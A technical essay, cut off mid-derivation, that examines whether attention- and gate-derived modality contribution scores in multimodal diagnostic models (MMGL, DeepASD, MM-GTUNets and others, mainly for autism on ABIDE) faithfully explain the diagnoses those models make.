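# Attention-derived modality contribution scores as clinical explanations of multimodal diagnostic models

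## Multimodal diagnosis, attention and what an explanation must do

A multimodal diagnostic model is a machine-learning model that takes several kinds of data about one patient and returns a diagnosis or the probability of one. Each kind of data, such as a brain scan, a cognitive test, a spinal-fluid assay or a record of age and sex, is called a *modality*. Some of these models also return a *modality contribution score*, a number for each modality that the model's developers present as its share in the diagnosis. In one family of models, the score comes from *attention*, the part of the network that sets how much the processing of one modality draws on each of the others. Researchers have proposed such scores as explanations for doctors, notably in autism spectrum disorder.

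Dementia is a typical application, because no single test measures all the biological markers that define Alzheimer's disease. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (Kamalov, 2026) uses six modalities, including MRI, amyloid PET (a scan that shows deposits of the protein amyloid), spinal-fluid markers, genotype and cognitive tests. Its model predicts whether a person with mild cognitive impairment will develop Alzheimer's dementia within 36 months. For autism, *Multi-modal Graph Learning for Disease Prediction* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) presents a model named MMGL. It converts each modality into a vector of a common length, mixes the vectors through attention and forms one representation per patient. It then links similar patients in a population graph and computes each diagnosis from the representations of the patient and their neighbours.

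Model developers have more than one reason for reporting which modality mattered. Zheng and colleagues offer their scores both as decision support for doctors and as inspiration for research on the disease. Kamalov adds a practical reason. Amyloid PET is expensive and patients often decline a lumbar puncture, so the most useful part of an explanation may be which test to order next. A doctor needs to know what the model relied on for a particular patient, whereas a researcher studying autism needs to learn something about the condition itself.

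### How attention works

MMGL uses scaled dot-product attention, which *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) described for machine translation. In that work, the network related pieces of text to one another. Zheng and colleagues use the same formula but "treat the modalities as words".

Suppose that the network has already turned modality *i* into a vector $x_i$. Three matrices, whose entries the network learns in training, produce three new vectors from it: a query $q_i = W_q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_k x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_v x_i$. The names suggest a search in a catalogue, where a query meets the keys of the stored items and the search returns their values. To find how well modality *i* matches modality *j*, the network takes the dot product of the query of *i* with the key of *j* (it multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products) and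 divides by the square root of their length *d*:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The softmax function then turns the match scores of modality *i* into weights. It raises the number *e* to the power of each score, which makes every term positive, and divides each term by the total:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m} e^{s_{im}}}$$

The output for modality *i* is the weighted sum of all the values, $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$, and modality *i* is said to "attend to" modality *j* with weight $a_{ij}$. With four modalities, the sixteen weights form a table called the attention matrix, which has a row for each modality that attends and a column for each modality that receives attention. The softmax works on each row separately (*On Dimension-Free Transformer*, 2025), so the weights in each row sum to one.

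In an invented example, the vectors have 64 entries and one modality's query has dot products of 16, 8, 0 and 0 with the four keys. Dividing by 8, the square root of 64, gives scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0. Their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 1, which give weights of roughly 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. Without the division, the first weight would exceed 0.999 and the others would be close to zero. Vaswani and colleagues introduced the scaling because dot products tend to grow with the number of entries in the vectors, and they suspected that large dot products push the softmax into a region where the gradients, the signals from which the network learns, become extremely small.

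The softmax responds only to differences between scores, so scores of −10, −11, −12 and −12 give exactly the same weights as 2, 1, 0 and 0. The four weights in a row always sum to one, and a reader cannot tell from them when none of the modalities was a good match.

Vaswani and colleagues mentioned as a side benefit that "self-attention could yield more interpretable models". They had inspected examples of their translation model's attention patterns and found that many seemed to follow the grammar and meaning of the sentences, but they did not test whether the patterns accounted for the translations.

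### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation of a model's output is an account, in words, numbers or pictures, of why the model returned that output for that input. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's *plausibility*, which is how convincing it is to humans, from its *faithfulness*, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Their follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), adds that an explanation can be plausible even if it is unfaithful or the model's output is wrong. Both terms come from research on language models, and Kamalov applies them to dementia prognosis.

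Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an explanation that is useful to users but false about what the model relied on. A system answers questions about a text and marks the words that supposedly led to each answer, but the marks are unrelated to how it computed the answer. It marks random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users soon learn that sensible-looking marks accompany good answers, and they make better decisions with the marks than without them.

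The case is contrived, but it exposes a problem with a common way of testing explanations. If users do better with an explanation, its plausibility correlates with the model's accuracy, but the explanation may still not be faithful at all. A panel of experts cannot certify faithfulness by inspecting the explanation either. Experts can judge whether it matches what they expected, and Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. A test of faithfulness has to check the explanation against the model's behaviour. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), which still uses these definitions, says more generally that the check must be able to refute the explanation.

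Real clinical models produce unfaithful explanations too. Kamalov took 307 people with complete records, hid some of their expensive tests from the model and filled the gaps by five standard methods, such as inserting an average value. He then used Shapley values, not attention, to calculate how much of the prediction to credit to each modality. A modality's Shapley value is its average effect over all combinations of the others. The hidden tests received between 12% and 23% of the credit, and between 28% and 45% when four were missing. A neurologist who read that amyloid PET had contributed to an Alzheimer's prediction would have little reason to doubt it, even if the patient had never had the scan.

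Jacovi and Goldberg ask for attention to be tested like any other explanation method, although it is often treated as exempt from such worries because its weights are part of the computation and don't have to be estimated afterwards. "Inherent interpretability is a claim until proven otherwise", they write, with attention as their example. They also point out that every explanation that assigns importance to parts of the input assumes that those parts contribute independently. Scoring each modality therefore assumes independent contributions from inputs that the designers combined because they expected them to interact.

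Jacovi and Goldberg treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies the model, so it must lose something, and a determined critic will always find an input on which it fails. They therefore want researchers to measure how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or group of inputs, and to ask whether the method is faithful enough for its purpose.

### Three questions about one score

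"Brain connectivity contributed most to this diagnosis" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for each is different.

Saying that connectivity data contributed most to a patient's diagnosis can be a claim about what the model used, namely that changing those data would have changed the output for this patient more than changing any other modality would have. Faithfulness concerns only whether this claim is true of the one trained network being explained. A second network, trained on the same patients to the same accuracy, might rely on something else.

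A claim about a modality's contribution can be a statement about what the data contain. A dataset may hold information about the diagnosis that a given model ignores. In *Deriving reproducible biomarkers from multi-site resting-state data*, Abraham, Milham and colleagues (2016) trained simple linear classifiers on connectivity alone, after statistically removing the effects of collection site, age and sex. The classifiers distinguished autistic from non-autistic participants with 67% accuracy, whereas guessing "not autistic" for everyone would have been right 54% of the time. The scans therefore carry some information about the label, though far from enough for a diagnosis.

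An explanation can also be a claim about what causes or marks autism in people generally, including those who have never been scanned. In *The Autism Brain Imaging Data Exchange*, Di Martino, Yan and colleagues compared 360 autistic males with 403 controls and found mostly weaker connections in the autistic group, with some stronger ones involving regions deep in the brain. They adjusted for age, IQ, site and head movement. Even with these adjustments, a difference between group averages is not enough to establish a marker that works for individuals or to determine what causes what.

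One reading can be true when another is false. If the autistic participants in a dataset moved more during their scans, the data would contain traces of that movement and a model might use them, even if movement in a scanner is not a mark of autism. Zheng and colleagues switch from one reading to another when they interpret their scores. They found high attention scores for connectivity among autistic participants and called this "quite consistent with the doctor's judgment in the actual diagnosis". Both works they cite in support are about connectivity research with MRI, not about how doctors diagnose autism.

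### How clinicians diagnose autism

Clinicians diagnose autism from a person's behaviour and developmental history, without a brain scan. Abraham and colleagues note that psychiatry in general lacks objective biological markers to use alongside the observation of signs and symptoms. Researchers do much of the imaging work in the hope of finding one.

Two diagnostic instruments are common in autism research. The Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule (ADOS) is a structured session in which an examiner observes the person's communication and social behaviour. The Autism Diagnostic Interview–Revised (ADI-R) is a long interview with a parent or other caregiver, much of it about early development. Di Martino and colleagues report that, across 20 autism imaging samples, research groups combined clinical judgment with one or both instruments in 13, used only the instruments in four, and relied on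 clinical judgment alone in three.

At one of these sites, the Kennedy Krieger Institute in Baltimore, the diagnostic assessment came before the MRI scan. According to ABIDE's *Autism Brain Imaging Data Exchange I*, parents completed the ADI-R by telephone before the first visit. The child did the ADOS on the day of that visit, and a clinician confirmed that the child met the criteria of the psychiatric manual in use at the time. The scan took place at a separate visit, typically within three months after the assessment.

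A model trained on such data learns to predict the outcome of a behavioural assessment from other evidence. Its connectivity score cannot match the doctor's grounds for the diagnosis, because the doctor had no scan. *DeepASD* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which presents a similar model, acknowledges that autism rating scales are the clinical gold standard and suggests adding them as a further modality. That would bring the model closer to clinical practice, but if the scales had helped to set the label, high accuracy would be easier to reach and harder to interpret.

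### The ABIDE benchmark

Both MMGL and DeepASD use data from the Autism Brain Imaging Data Exchange (ABIDE). The first ABIDE release, in August 2012, pooled existing scans of 1,112 people (539 autistic, 573 controls) from 17 sites in several countries. The scans are resting-state functional MRI (fMRI), which records slow changes in brain activity while the person lies in the scanner with no task. The sites had not coordinated in advance, and their scanners, instructions and recruitment differed.

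Abraham and colleagues cut the sample to 871 people, 403 autistic and 468 controls, after three experts checked the scans for incomplete brain coverage, strong head movement and scanner artefacts. Later groups used the same selection so that they could compare results. The sample contains 727 males and 144 females, aged 6 to 64. The sites still differ greatly in size and average age. In a nearly identical sample of 870, *A Framework for Comparison and Interpretation of Machine Learning Classifiers* lists 172 participants from New York University and 11 from Carnegie Mellon, with site average ages ranging from about 10 to almost 34.

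MMGL and DeepASD divide what ABIDE holds on each person into the same four modalities.

| Modality | Contents | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic data | Characteristics such as age and sex | The person |
| Anatomical scan quality | Six measures of the structural image, such as signal-to-noise ratio, smoothness and share of artefact voxels | The scan |
| Functional scan quality | Ten measures of the fMRI recording, such as outlier voxels, ghost images and head movement | The scan |
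| fMRI connectivity | Correlations between the activity of pairs of brain regions | The person's brain, as the scan recorded it |

The connectivity data are by far the largest of the four. MMGL and DeepASD both follow the data preparation in *Disease Prediction using Graph Convolutional Networks*, where Parisot, Ktena and colleagues (2018) divided the brain into 111 regions and correlated the activity of every pair, which gives 6,105 numbers per person. The Preprocessed Connectomes Project defines the quality measures on its *quality assessment* page and suggests using them to find outliers, the ordinary purpose of quality control, whereas MMGL and DeepASD use them as evidence for a diagnosis.

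Two of the four modalities thus mainly describe the scan rather than the person, though six of the ten functional measures also carry some information about how the participant behaved in the scanner. Three of these six record head movement, such as the percentage of frames in which the head shifted by more than 0.2 millimetres. The other three, including the share of outlier voxels, capture irregularities over the course of the recording, which head movement often causes. The remaining four functional measures describe the average image, including its smoothness and ghosting.

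Accuracy on the 871 people has risen since Abraham and colleagues reported 67%. Parisot and colleagues reached 70.4% with connectivity features and a population graph built from non-imaging data such as sex and site. With all four modalities, Chen and colleagues report 87.4% and Zheng and colleagues 89.8%. The newer models differ from the older ones in architecture as well as input, so we cannot tell from these figures how much of the gain came from brain connectivity and how much from the quality of the scans.

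## How modality scores are computed from attention

The newer models reached higher accuracy on ABIDE with more kinds of data, but accuracy doesn't show which kinds mattered for a particular patient. Zheng and colleagues take their contribution scores from MMGL's attention matrix, while other developers calculate similar-looking scores from other parts of their networks. The formulas differ so much that a score of 60% can mean quite different things in different models.

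### From raw data to the attention matrix

A dot product needs two vectors of equal length, which the four ABIDE modalities do not provide, so MMGL begins by multiplying each modality's data by a matrix of its own. If $x^m$ is the raw data for modality *m* and $W^m$ is the matrix that the network has learned for it, the result is

$$\hat{x}^m = (W^m)^\top x^m$$

All four resulting vectors have $d_f$ entries. This step compresses the connectivity data and expands the six quality measurements, and the network then processes all four vectors in the same way.

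MMGL then applies the attention formula from the previous section to these vectors, using the same query, key and value matrices for every modality. Zheng and colleagues write *P* for a patient's attention matrix, whose entry $P_{ij}$ is the weight $a_{ij}$, and *M* for the number of modalities.

The network uses *P* to mix the values. If the rows of *V* are the value vectors of the modalities, the mixed vectors are the rows of

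$$\hat{V} = (\alpha I + P)V$$

Here *I* is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and α is a number that the designers choose. Zheng and colleagues call the term α*I* "self-preservation" and set α to 1. Each modality then keeps one full copy of its own value and adds the attention-weighted mixture to it:

$$\hat{v}_i = v_i + \sum_{j} P_{ij} v_j$$

The extra copy is meant to preserve the modality's original information and to keep the gradients from vanishing during training. Another learned matrix then condenses the four mixed vectors into one representation of the patient, and MMGL attaches the sixteen entries of *P* to this representation.

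### The score and a worked example

Zheng and colleagues define the contribution scores of a patient as

$$C = \frac{1}{M}\mathbf{1}^\top P, \qquad \text{or} \qquad C_j = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} P_{ij}$$

The symbol **1** stands for a column of ones, and multiplying by it adds up each column of the matrix. A modality's score is therefore the mean of its column, or the average attention it receives from all modalities, including itself. Every row of *P* sums to one, so a patient's scores also sum to one. With four modalities, an equal share is 0.25.

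The following attention matrix is invented. Each row shows how one modality divides its attention.

| Attending modality | Demographic data | Anatomical quality | Functional quality | fMRI connectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic data | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Anatomical quality | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Functional quality | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| fMRI connectivity | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
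| **Score (column mean)** | **0.125** | **0.125** | **0.125** | **0.625** |

The connectivity column adds up to 2.50, which divided by four gives a score of 0.625. Each of the other columns adds up to 0.50, which gives 0.125. A doctor who saw these scores would take them to mean that connectivity contributed 62.5% and each of the other modalities 12.5%.

Averaging discards most of the matrix. Suppose that demographic data and the two quality modalities each gave half of its attention to itself and half to connectivity, while connectivity attended only to itself. The columns would still add up to 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 2.50, so the scores would be identical, even though the first three modalities would no longer exchange information with one another as they do in the table.

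The score also omits the self-preservation term. In the first row of the example, the mixed vector for demographic data contains 1.10 parts of its own value, 0.10 of anatomical quality, 0.20 of functional quality and 0.60 of connectivity. The demographic value is the largest part, yet demographic data score only 0.125. If we instead take the column means of *I* + *P* and halve them so that they sum to one, connectivity falls from 0.625 to about 0.44 and each of the others rises to about 0.19. Connectivity still ranks first, but a large enough α would bring all four scores arbitrarily close to 0.25. Changing α would not affect the published scores unless the attention weights also changed.

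The formula also does not include the diagnosis or its probability, so a connectivity score of 0.625 could occur whether the connectivity data made autism look more or less likely. Zheng and colleagues nevertheless define the score as the contribution "for the diagnosis" of the patient.

A model with several attention heads, which are copies of the attention step that run side by side with their own matrices, produces several versions of *P* for each patient. Anyone applying the formula to such a model has to decide whether to average these versions, pick one or report them all. An earlier, shorter version of the MMGL paper, also by Zheng and colleagues, used four heads. It suggested averaging *P* over all patients to obtain a general map of how the modalities relate, but it did not report contribution scores.

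### An index in the printed equation

Someone who tried to reproduce the scores from the published paper would run into a difficulty. Zheng and colleagues print the attention formula as

$$P_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\tau)}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} \exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\tau)}$$

where τ is the square root of $d_f$. The sum below the line runs over *i*, the index of the modality that attends. Read literally, the formula divides each entry by the total of its column, so every column of *P* sums to one. Its mean is then 1/*M*, and with four modalities every patient would get 0.25 for everything, whatever the data.

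The authors cannot have meant this, because their charts show unequal scores. They also describe row *i* as the concern of modality *i* for each modality, which fits weights that sum to one along the row, and they cite Vaswani and colleagues for the attention function. The sum should run over the modalities that receive attention. The earlier version of the paper has the same index, so it is probably a slip that the authors carried over. If the program divides by row totals, the slip matters little, but a reader who implemented the printed equation would get an uninformative score.

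### The autism case study

Zheng and colleagues calculated and charted the scores for each of ten randomly chosen ABIDE participants, some autistic and some controls. In the autistic group, connectivity scored well above the other modalities. Among the controls, the scores were more even across modalities and varied more from person to person. They then averaged the scores over everyone in each class and found roughly the same pattern.

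The paper calls the connectivity score "significantly higher", but supports this with the charts, not a statistical test. The evaluation used ten-fold cross-validation, which trains the model ten times and holds back a different tenth of the people each time. The paper does not specify which of the ten trained models produced the scores, or whether that model's training data included the ten people.

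The charts group people by recorded class, whereas the authors write about what happens "when the subject is diagnosed as ASD". Recorded class and the model's diagnosis usually match. MMGL recognised about 90% of the autistic participants, so if the scores came from people outside the training set, about one in ten of the scores in the autism average would belong to someone the model had classified as a control.

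The flatter scores among controls are hard to interpret. Zheng and colleagues suggest that controls are more varied than autistic people, but class averages cannot show whether attention is spread evenly in each control or concentrated on different modalities in different controls. Training may also have contributed to the contrast between the classes, because MMGL includes a small auxiliary classifier that learns to predict the diagnosis from the attention matrix alone, which favors attention patterns that differ by class.

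The ablations in the paper replace parts of the network but keep all four modalities. On ABIDE, the full model reached 89.8% accuracy. Accuracy was 87.4% with an ordinary feed-forward network in place of the attention module, and 82.1% with simple joining of the modalities. It fell to 70.9% when the learned population graph was replaced with one that the researchers built from non-imaging data by an earlier method. Because every model had access to all four modalities, these results don't measure how much any modality contributed. Removing connectivity and measuring the loss of accuracy would have checked the scores directly.

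The version with the feed-forward network came within about 2.3 percentage points of MMGL, a gap smaller than the variation between folds. It would have relied on some modalities more than others, as MMGL does, but it has no inter-modal attention from which to calculate contribution scores.

### Scores from gates

Many models combine modalities with gates, which are learned multipliers that strengthen or weaken each modality's representation before the network adds the representations together. Developers often report gate weights the same way they report attention scores.

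Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MM-GTUNETS*, present a gated model for autism and for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). They use the same 871 people from ABIDE but divide the data differently, with fMRI connectivity on the imaging side and sex, age and acquisition site on the non-imaging side. They leave out the scan-quality measures that MMGL treats as two modalities. In their comparison MMGL reaches 80.3%, compared with 89.8% in its own paper. The missing quality measures might account for part of the difference if they gave MMGL the same reduced inputs as their own model, though they also divided the brain into regions differently.

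The network produces one embedding (a vector that represents the data) for the imaging side and another for the non-imaging side of each person, and it averages the two into a shared embedding. If $Z_{img}$, $Z_{non}$ and $Z_{sh}$ are the tables of these embeddings for everyone in the dataset, the gates for each table are

$$\tau = \tanh(WZ + B)$$

with a separate *W* and *B* for each of the three. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The network then multiplies each embedding by its gates, entry by entry, and adds the results:

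$$Z_{final} = \tau_{sh} \odot Z_{sh} + \tau_{img} \odot Z_{img} + \tau_{non} \odot Z_{non}$$

To obtain a score, Cai and colleagues measure how large the gates of each side are in comparison with the shared gates, and apply a softmax to the two ratios:

$$r_m = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\tau_m^\top \tau_m)}{\mathrm{tr}(\tau_{sh}^\top \tau_{sh})}, \qquad \omega_m = \frac{e^{r_m}}{e^{r_{img}} + e^{r_{non}}}$$

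The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Cai and colleagues write it with two arguments, as tr(τ, τ). The formula above is the natural reading of that notation, and it makes each trace the sum of all the squared gates. Squaring removes the sign, so a gate of −0.8, which reverses an entry of the embedding, counts as much as a gate of 0.8. The sum also appears to run over everyone in the table, in which case the formula gives one pair of scores for the whole dataset and no scores for individuals.

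The softmax makes the score also depend on the shared gates. Suppose the squared gates add up to 300 for imaging, 100 for non-imaging data and 200 for the shared embedding. Dividing by the shared total gives ratios of 1.5 and 0.5, and imaging scores 0.73. If the imaging and non-imaging totals stayed the same, imaging would score 0.88 with a shared total of 100 and 0.62 with a shared total of 400.

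Cai and colleagues also use the symbols $\omega_{img}$ and $\omega_{non}$ for "learnable parameters" in the model's training objective, where they multiply penalties on the structure of the population graph. It is unclear whether these parameters are the scores themselves. If they are, the network could improve its objective by shifting weight to the modality with the smaller penalty, and the scores would partly reflect which penalty was smaller.

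fMRI had the highest average weight over ten folds on both the autism and the ADHD data. Sex, age and site had fairly similar weights, with sex somewhat higher. The weights for these three come from another part of the model, which decides which people to link in the population graph. Two people who share a characteristic count as a reward if they also share a diagnosis and as a penalty if they don't. The weight for sex therefore describes how useful sex was for linking people. Unlike Zheng and colleagues, Cai and colleagues also ran the model without imaging or without non-imaging data, and imaging dominated there too.

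A more common design has a single gate weight per modality. In Chen and Huang (2026), in *Multimodal behavioral phenotyping for depressive-spectrum classification and severity estimation*, the modalities are eye movements, facial behaviour and the wording of what participants said. An encoder turns each modality into an embedding $h_m$, and a gating network assigns it a weight $\alpha_m$. The combined representation is

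$$h = \sum_m \alpha_m h_m$$

The weights are normalised, so each is a share of the total. The gating network receives the embeddings and two indicators of data quality, which are whether each modality is available and what fraction of it is missing. Among participants with much missing data, the weights shifted towards the more complete modalities. A low gate weight for eye tracking may therefore mean that eye movements carry little information about depression, or only that the recording was poor.

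Gates can also weight whole models. Revathy and Karthiga (2025), in *Cross-modal privacy-preserving synthesis and mixture-of-experts ensemble for robust ASD prediction*, combine five classifiers, which they call experts. A small gating network weights the experts' logits, the raw outputs that a classifier produces before it converts them into probabilities. In its basic form, such a combination is

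$$z = \sum_{k=1}^{5} g_k z_k$$

where $z_k$ is the output of expert *k* and $g_k$ its weight. One of the experts is itself a network that combines modalities, so a weight of 0.4 on that expert cannot be assigned to brain imaging or to behaviour. Revathy and Karthiga also add a term to the training objective that depends on the entropy of the weights, a measure of how evenly they are spread. Developers use such terms to stop a gate from settling on one expert. With a term of this kind, the evenness of the weights is partly a result of the designers' preference.

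### A weight for each patient graph

DeepASD has the same four modalities as MMGL, but its scores come from the population graph. Chen and colleagues build one graph per modality. Two people have a strong link in the demographic graph if their demographic representations point in similar directions, and likewise for the other three. The model then adds up the four tables of link strengths:

$$A = \sum_{k=1}^{4} w_k A_k$$

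Here $A_k$ is the table for modality *k* and $w_k$ is a weight the network learns. The paper reports these weights as the importance of each modality, and fMRI has the largest weight.

The weight $w_k$ is indexed by modality but not by patient, so every patient in the dataset gets the same four weights. They cannot explain why the model diagnosed one patient and not another. The weights describe how much each modality counts when the model measures similarity between patients. Each patient's own data reach the classifier by a separate route, in which the network concatenates the four representations without applying $w_k$.

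Even for the graph, the weights may not be directly comparable. For example, connectivity could have a weight of 0.5 and links with an average strength of 0.3, while demographic data have a weight of 0.3 and links with an average strength of 0.9. Connectivity would then add 0.15 to a typical link and demographic data would add 0.27, even though connectivity has the larger weight.

Chen and colleagues had also given fMRI a special role before the model learned any weights. They describe it as the most informative modality and as the anchor to which an earlier part of the network aligns the others. This design makes a large weight for fMRI less surprising.

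Their second dataset contains 949 people from ABIDE and again has four modalities, but three of them are the same fMRI scans, which the researchers divided into regions using three different brain atlases. The fourth is demographic data, so imaging has three weights and demographic data has one. Any score that divides a total among modalities depends on how the developers defined those modalities, and a reader who sees only "atlas 1: 30%" could easily miss that two other entries describe the same scan.

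### Attention from a classification token

Transformers, which are networks built from layers of attention, often include a classification token, an extra vector that does not represent any part of the input. This token attends to all the pieces of input, and the network uses its final state as a summary. The attention it gives to each modality seems a natural candidate for a contribution score, because its weights form a single row and there is no need to average over rows.

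Protani, Taiello and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Transformer-GNN for Privacy-Preserving Brain Tumor Localization with Modality-Level Explainability*, calculate such a score for a model that locates brain tumours. It uses four types of MRI image: T1, T1 with a contrast agent (T1ce), T2 and FLAIR. The model divides the brain into small regions and classifies each as tumour or not. Every region supplies 90 patches of each image type, 360 in all, and the classification token attends to them through three layers with six heads each. The score of image type *m* in layer *l* is

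$$\text{Attention}_{l,m} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{1}{n_m}\sum_{j \in m}\alpha^{(l,h)}_{cls,j}$$

where *H* is the number of heads, $n_m$ is the number of patches of type *m*, and $\alpha^{(l,h)}_{cls,j}$ is the attention from the classification token to patch *j*. Here all four types have 90 patches, so it makes no difference to the ranking whether one averages or adds up the attention over patches. If one type had 900 patches and another 90, the two methods could produce opposite rankings.

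Unlike the other developers, Protani and colleagues test the attention differences statistically. They compare attention to T2 and FLAIR with attention to the two kinds of T1 on the full test set, about a fifth of 1,251 scans, and correct for multiple comparisons. They also report Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Values above 0.8 are conventionally considered large.

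| Layer | Extra attention to T2 and FLAIR | Significance | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (first) | −0.2% | *p* = 1.0 | not reported |
| 1 | +20.1% | *p* < 0.001 | 3.70 |
| 2 (last) | +9.7% | *p* < 0.001 | 1.47 |

The preference for T2 and FLAIR in the later layers is therefore not a chance result from a few scans. The tests reject the null hypothesis that the token attends equally to the image types, which shows only that attention is unequal. They do not establish the authors' conclusion that the analysis reveals which image types "drive the model predictions". The authors support this conclusion by noting that radiologists use T2 and FLAIR to judge swelling and tumour boundaries. To test whether the predictions depend on FLAIR, they would have had to remove or alter the FLAIR images, which they did not do.

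The results also depend on the layer. A reader of layer 0 would conclude that the two pairs of images matter equally, while a reader of layer 1 would see a preference twice as strong as in layer 2. Protani and colleagues describe attention as growing in "deeper" layers, but it peaks in the middle. The formula does not specify which layer a clinician should see.

The researchers also used the T1 image to draw the region boundaries and remove the background before any data reached the transformer. If the T1 image were poor, the regions would be wrong for all four image types. The attention scores do not include this contribution from T1 because it occurs before the attention layers.

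### Cross-attention between modalities

In cross-attention, a modality attends only to the others. Liu and Liang (2026), in *Deep learning-based cross-attention fusion of multimodal MRI for survival prediction*, apply it to glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. Their model predicts survival, not a diagnosis, from T1, contrast-enhanced T1 and T2 images of 386 patients. A separate network extracts features from each image type. The features of one type then provide the queries, and the features of the other two provide the keys and values. Leaving out a normalisation step and the division into heads, the result for image type *m* is

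$$\hat{F}_m = F_m + \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{Q_m K_{other}^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V_{other}$$

Liu and Liang average the attention weights for each pair of image types and present them in a three-by-three heatmap. The diagonal is empty because no image type attends to itself. The two remaining cells in each row sum to one, so a value of 0.5 means that the two other image types are weighted equally. As in MMGL, a modality's own features also pass through the attention step unchanged, as the term $F_m$, but the heatmap has no cell for them.

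Contrast-enhanced T1 received the most attention on average. Liu and Liang link this to biology, since the contrast agent shows where the tumour has damaged the blood-brain barrier. They also suggest that the model may shift attention to T2 in patients whose tumours take up little contrast agent. They present both ideas as exploratory and warn against reading them as causal evidence.

Their other results support that caution. They trained a model on each image type alone and measured its C-index, the proportion of comparable pairs of patients in which the model assigns the higher risk to the one who died sooner. Guessing gives 0.5. The pooled results were nearly equal, at 0.594 for contrast-enhanced T1, 0.595 for T2 and 0.590 for plain T1. They therefore don't support the idea that contrast-enhanced T1 attracted attention because it held more information about survival. They don't refute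 the heatmap either, because an image type could contribute more in combination than it does alone.

The study also included a model that used the same three feature extractors but joined their features without cross-attention. It reached 0.604, against 0.629 with cross-attention, and tests of a related accuracy measure found no significant difference between the models. Much of the predictive information is evidently available without the attention step. As with MMGL, the heatmap describes a component that could be removed with only a modest drop in performance.

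### The formulas side by side

The table gives the quantity that the developers report, or could report, as the weight of a modality *m*.

| Model | What the weights multiply | Reported quantity | One set of numbers for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMGL (autism) | Values of the modalities | $\frac{1}{M}\sum_i P_{im}$ | Patient |
| MM-GTUNets (autism, ADHD) | Entries of the embeddings | Softmax of $r_m$ | Dataset |
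| DeepASD (autism) | Patient graphs | $w_m$ | Trained model |
| Gated fusion (depression) | Embeddings of the modalities | $\alpha_m$ | Patient |
| Mixture of experts (autism) | Outputs of five classifiers | $g_k$ for expert *k* | Patient |
| Classification token (brain tumour) | Values of image patches | Mean of $\alpha_{cls,j}$ over patches and heads | Brain region and layer |
| Cross-attention (glioblastoma) | Values of the other image types | Mean attention from type *i* to type *m* | Patient and attending image type |

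Three of these models, MMGL, MM-GTUNets and DeepASD, rank fMRI first for autism. Their agreement is not independent confirmation, because all three use data from the same 871 people. It is also less informative because their scores measure different quantities, namely attention received, the size of gates and the weight of a graph.

### Two scores for one model

The depression study is a rare case in which researchers read two kinds of score from a single network. Chen and Huang recruited 186 people: 62 with major depression, 62 with milder symptoms below the diagnostic threshold, and 62 without depression. Their basic model has only the gates. An extended version adds a transformer to them, in which a classification token attends to one token per modality.

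In the extended model, the gates weighted facial behaviour most, eye tracking next and language least. The classification token gave language relatively more weight than the gates did. Chen and Huang do not state whether language moved up in the ranking, so the two scores may differ only in degree. Still, each score would give a clinician a different answer about how much a patient's words mattered.

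Chen and Huang reconcile the two scores by proposing that language serves mainly as context for interpreting the other modalities. The gates would then capture language's small direct contribution, and the attention weights would capture its influence on how the network processes faces and eye movements. This is possible, but a similar explanation could be given for almost any disagreement between two scores, so it needs to be tested separately.

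The researchers also applied Integrated Gradients to one of the trained models. This method credits each input feature by tracking how the output changes as the features move from a neutral baseline to their actual values. Facial features dominated in 27 of 28 people, and language generally contributed little, which matches the gates more closely than it matches the attention weights. Removing the transformer did not consistently worsen classification. If language had an important influence through the transformer, removing the transformer should have done more damage, although a retrained network can find other ways to use the same information. The ablations removed parts of the network but not the language input, so the size of language's contribution remains open.

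## Why the score can differ from what drives the diagnosis

Chen and Huang's two scores gave different estimates of how much language mattered, and neither formula can establish how much it did. Both formulas describe weights inside the network, but a weight's effect on the diagnosis depends on the calculations that follow it. MMGL's contribution scores are the column means of the attention matrix *P*, and the model performs several more steps between that matrix and the diagnosis.

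### The copy that bypasses attention

Because MMGL keeps a full copy of each modality's own value, its mixing matrix is *I* + *P*, not *P*. Column *j* of this matrix adds up to $1 + MC_j$, where *M* is the number of modalities and $C_j$ the score of modality *j*. All the entries together add up to 2*M*. The share of modality *j* in the total mixing weight is therefore

$$\frac{1 + MC_j}{2M} = \frac{1}{2M} + \frac{C_j}{2}$$

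In the earlier four-modality example, connectivity has five times the score of any other modality but only about 2.3 times the mixing weight. With four modalities, a modality's mixing weight always lies between 0.125 and 0.625, while its score can range from 0 to 1.

This discrepancy is mild, because the modalities keep their order and anyone who knows the formula can correct for it. More importantly, the copy carries each modality's own value to the next layer even if the modality receives almost no attention, so the network may still use a modality whose score is near zero.

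### What the next layer does with the mixture

The next layer joins the four mixed vectors end to end and multiplies them by a matrix that has a separate block of learned weights for each modality. The effect is easier to follow if every value is a single number and the layer has a single output *y*. If $w_i$ is the weight on the mixed value of modality *i*, the output is

$$y = \sum_i w_i\Big(v_i + \sum_j P_{ij}v_j\Big) = \sum_j \beta_j v_j, \qquad \beta_j = w_j + \sum_i w_i P_{ij}$$

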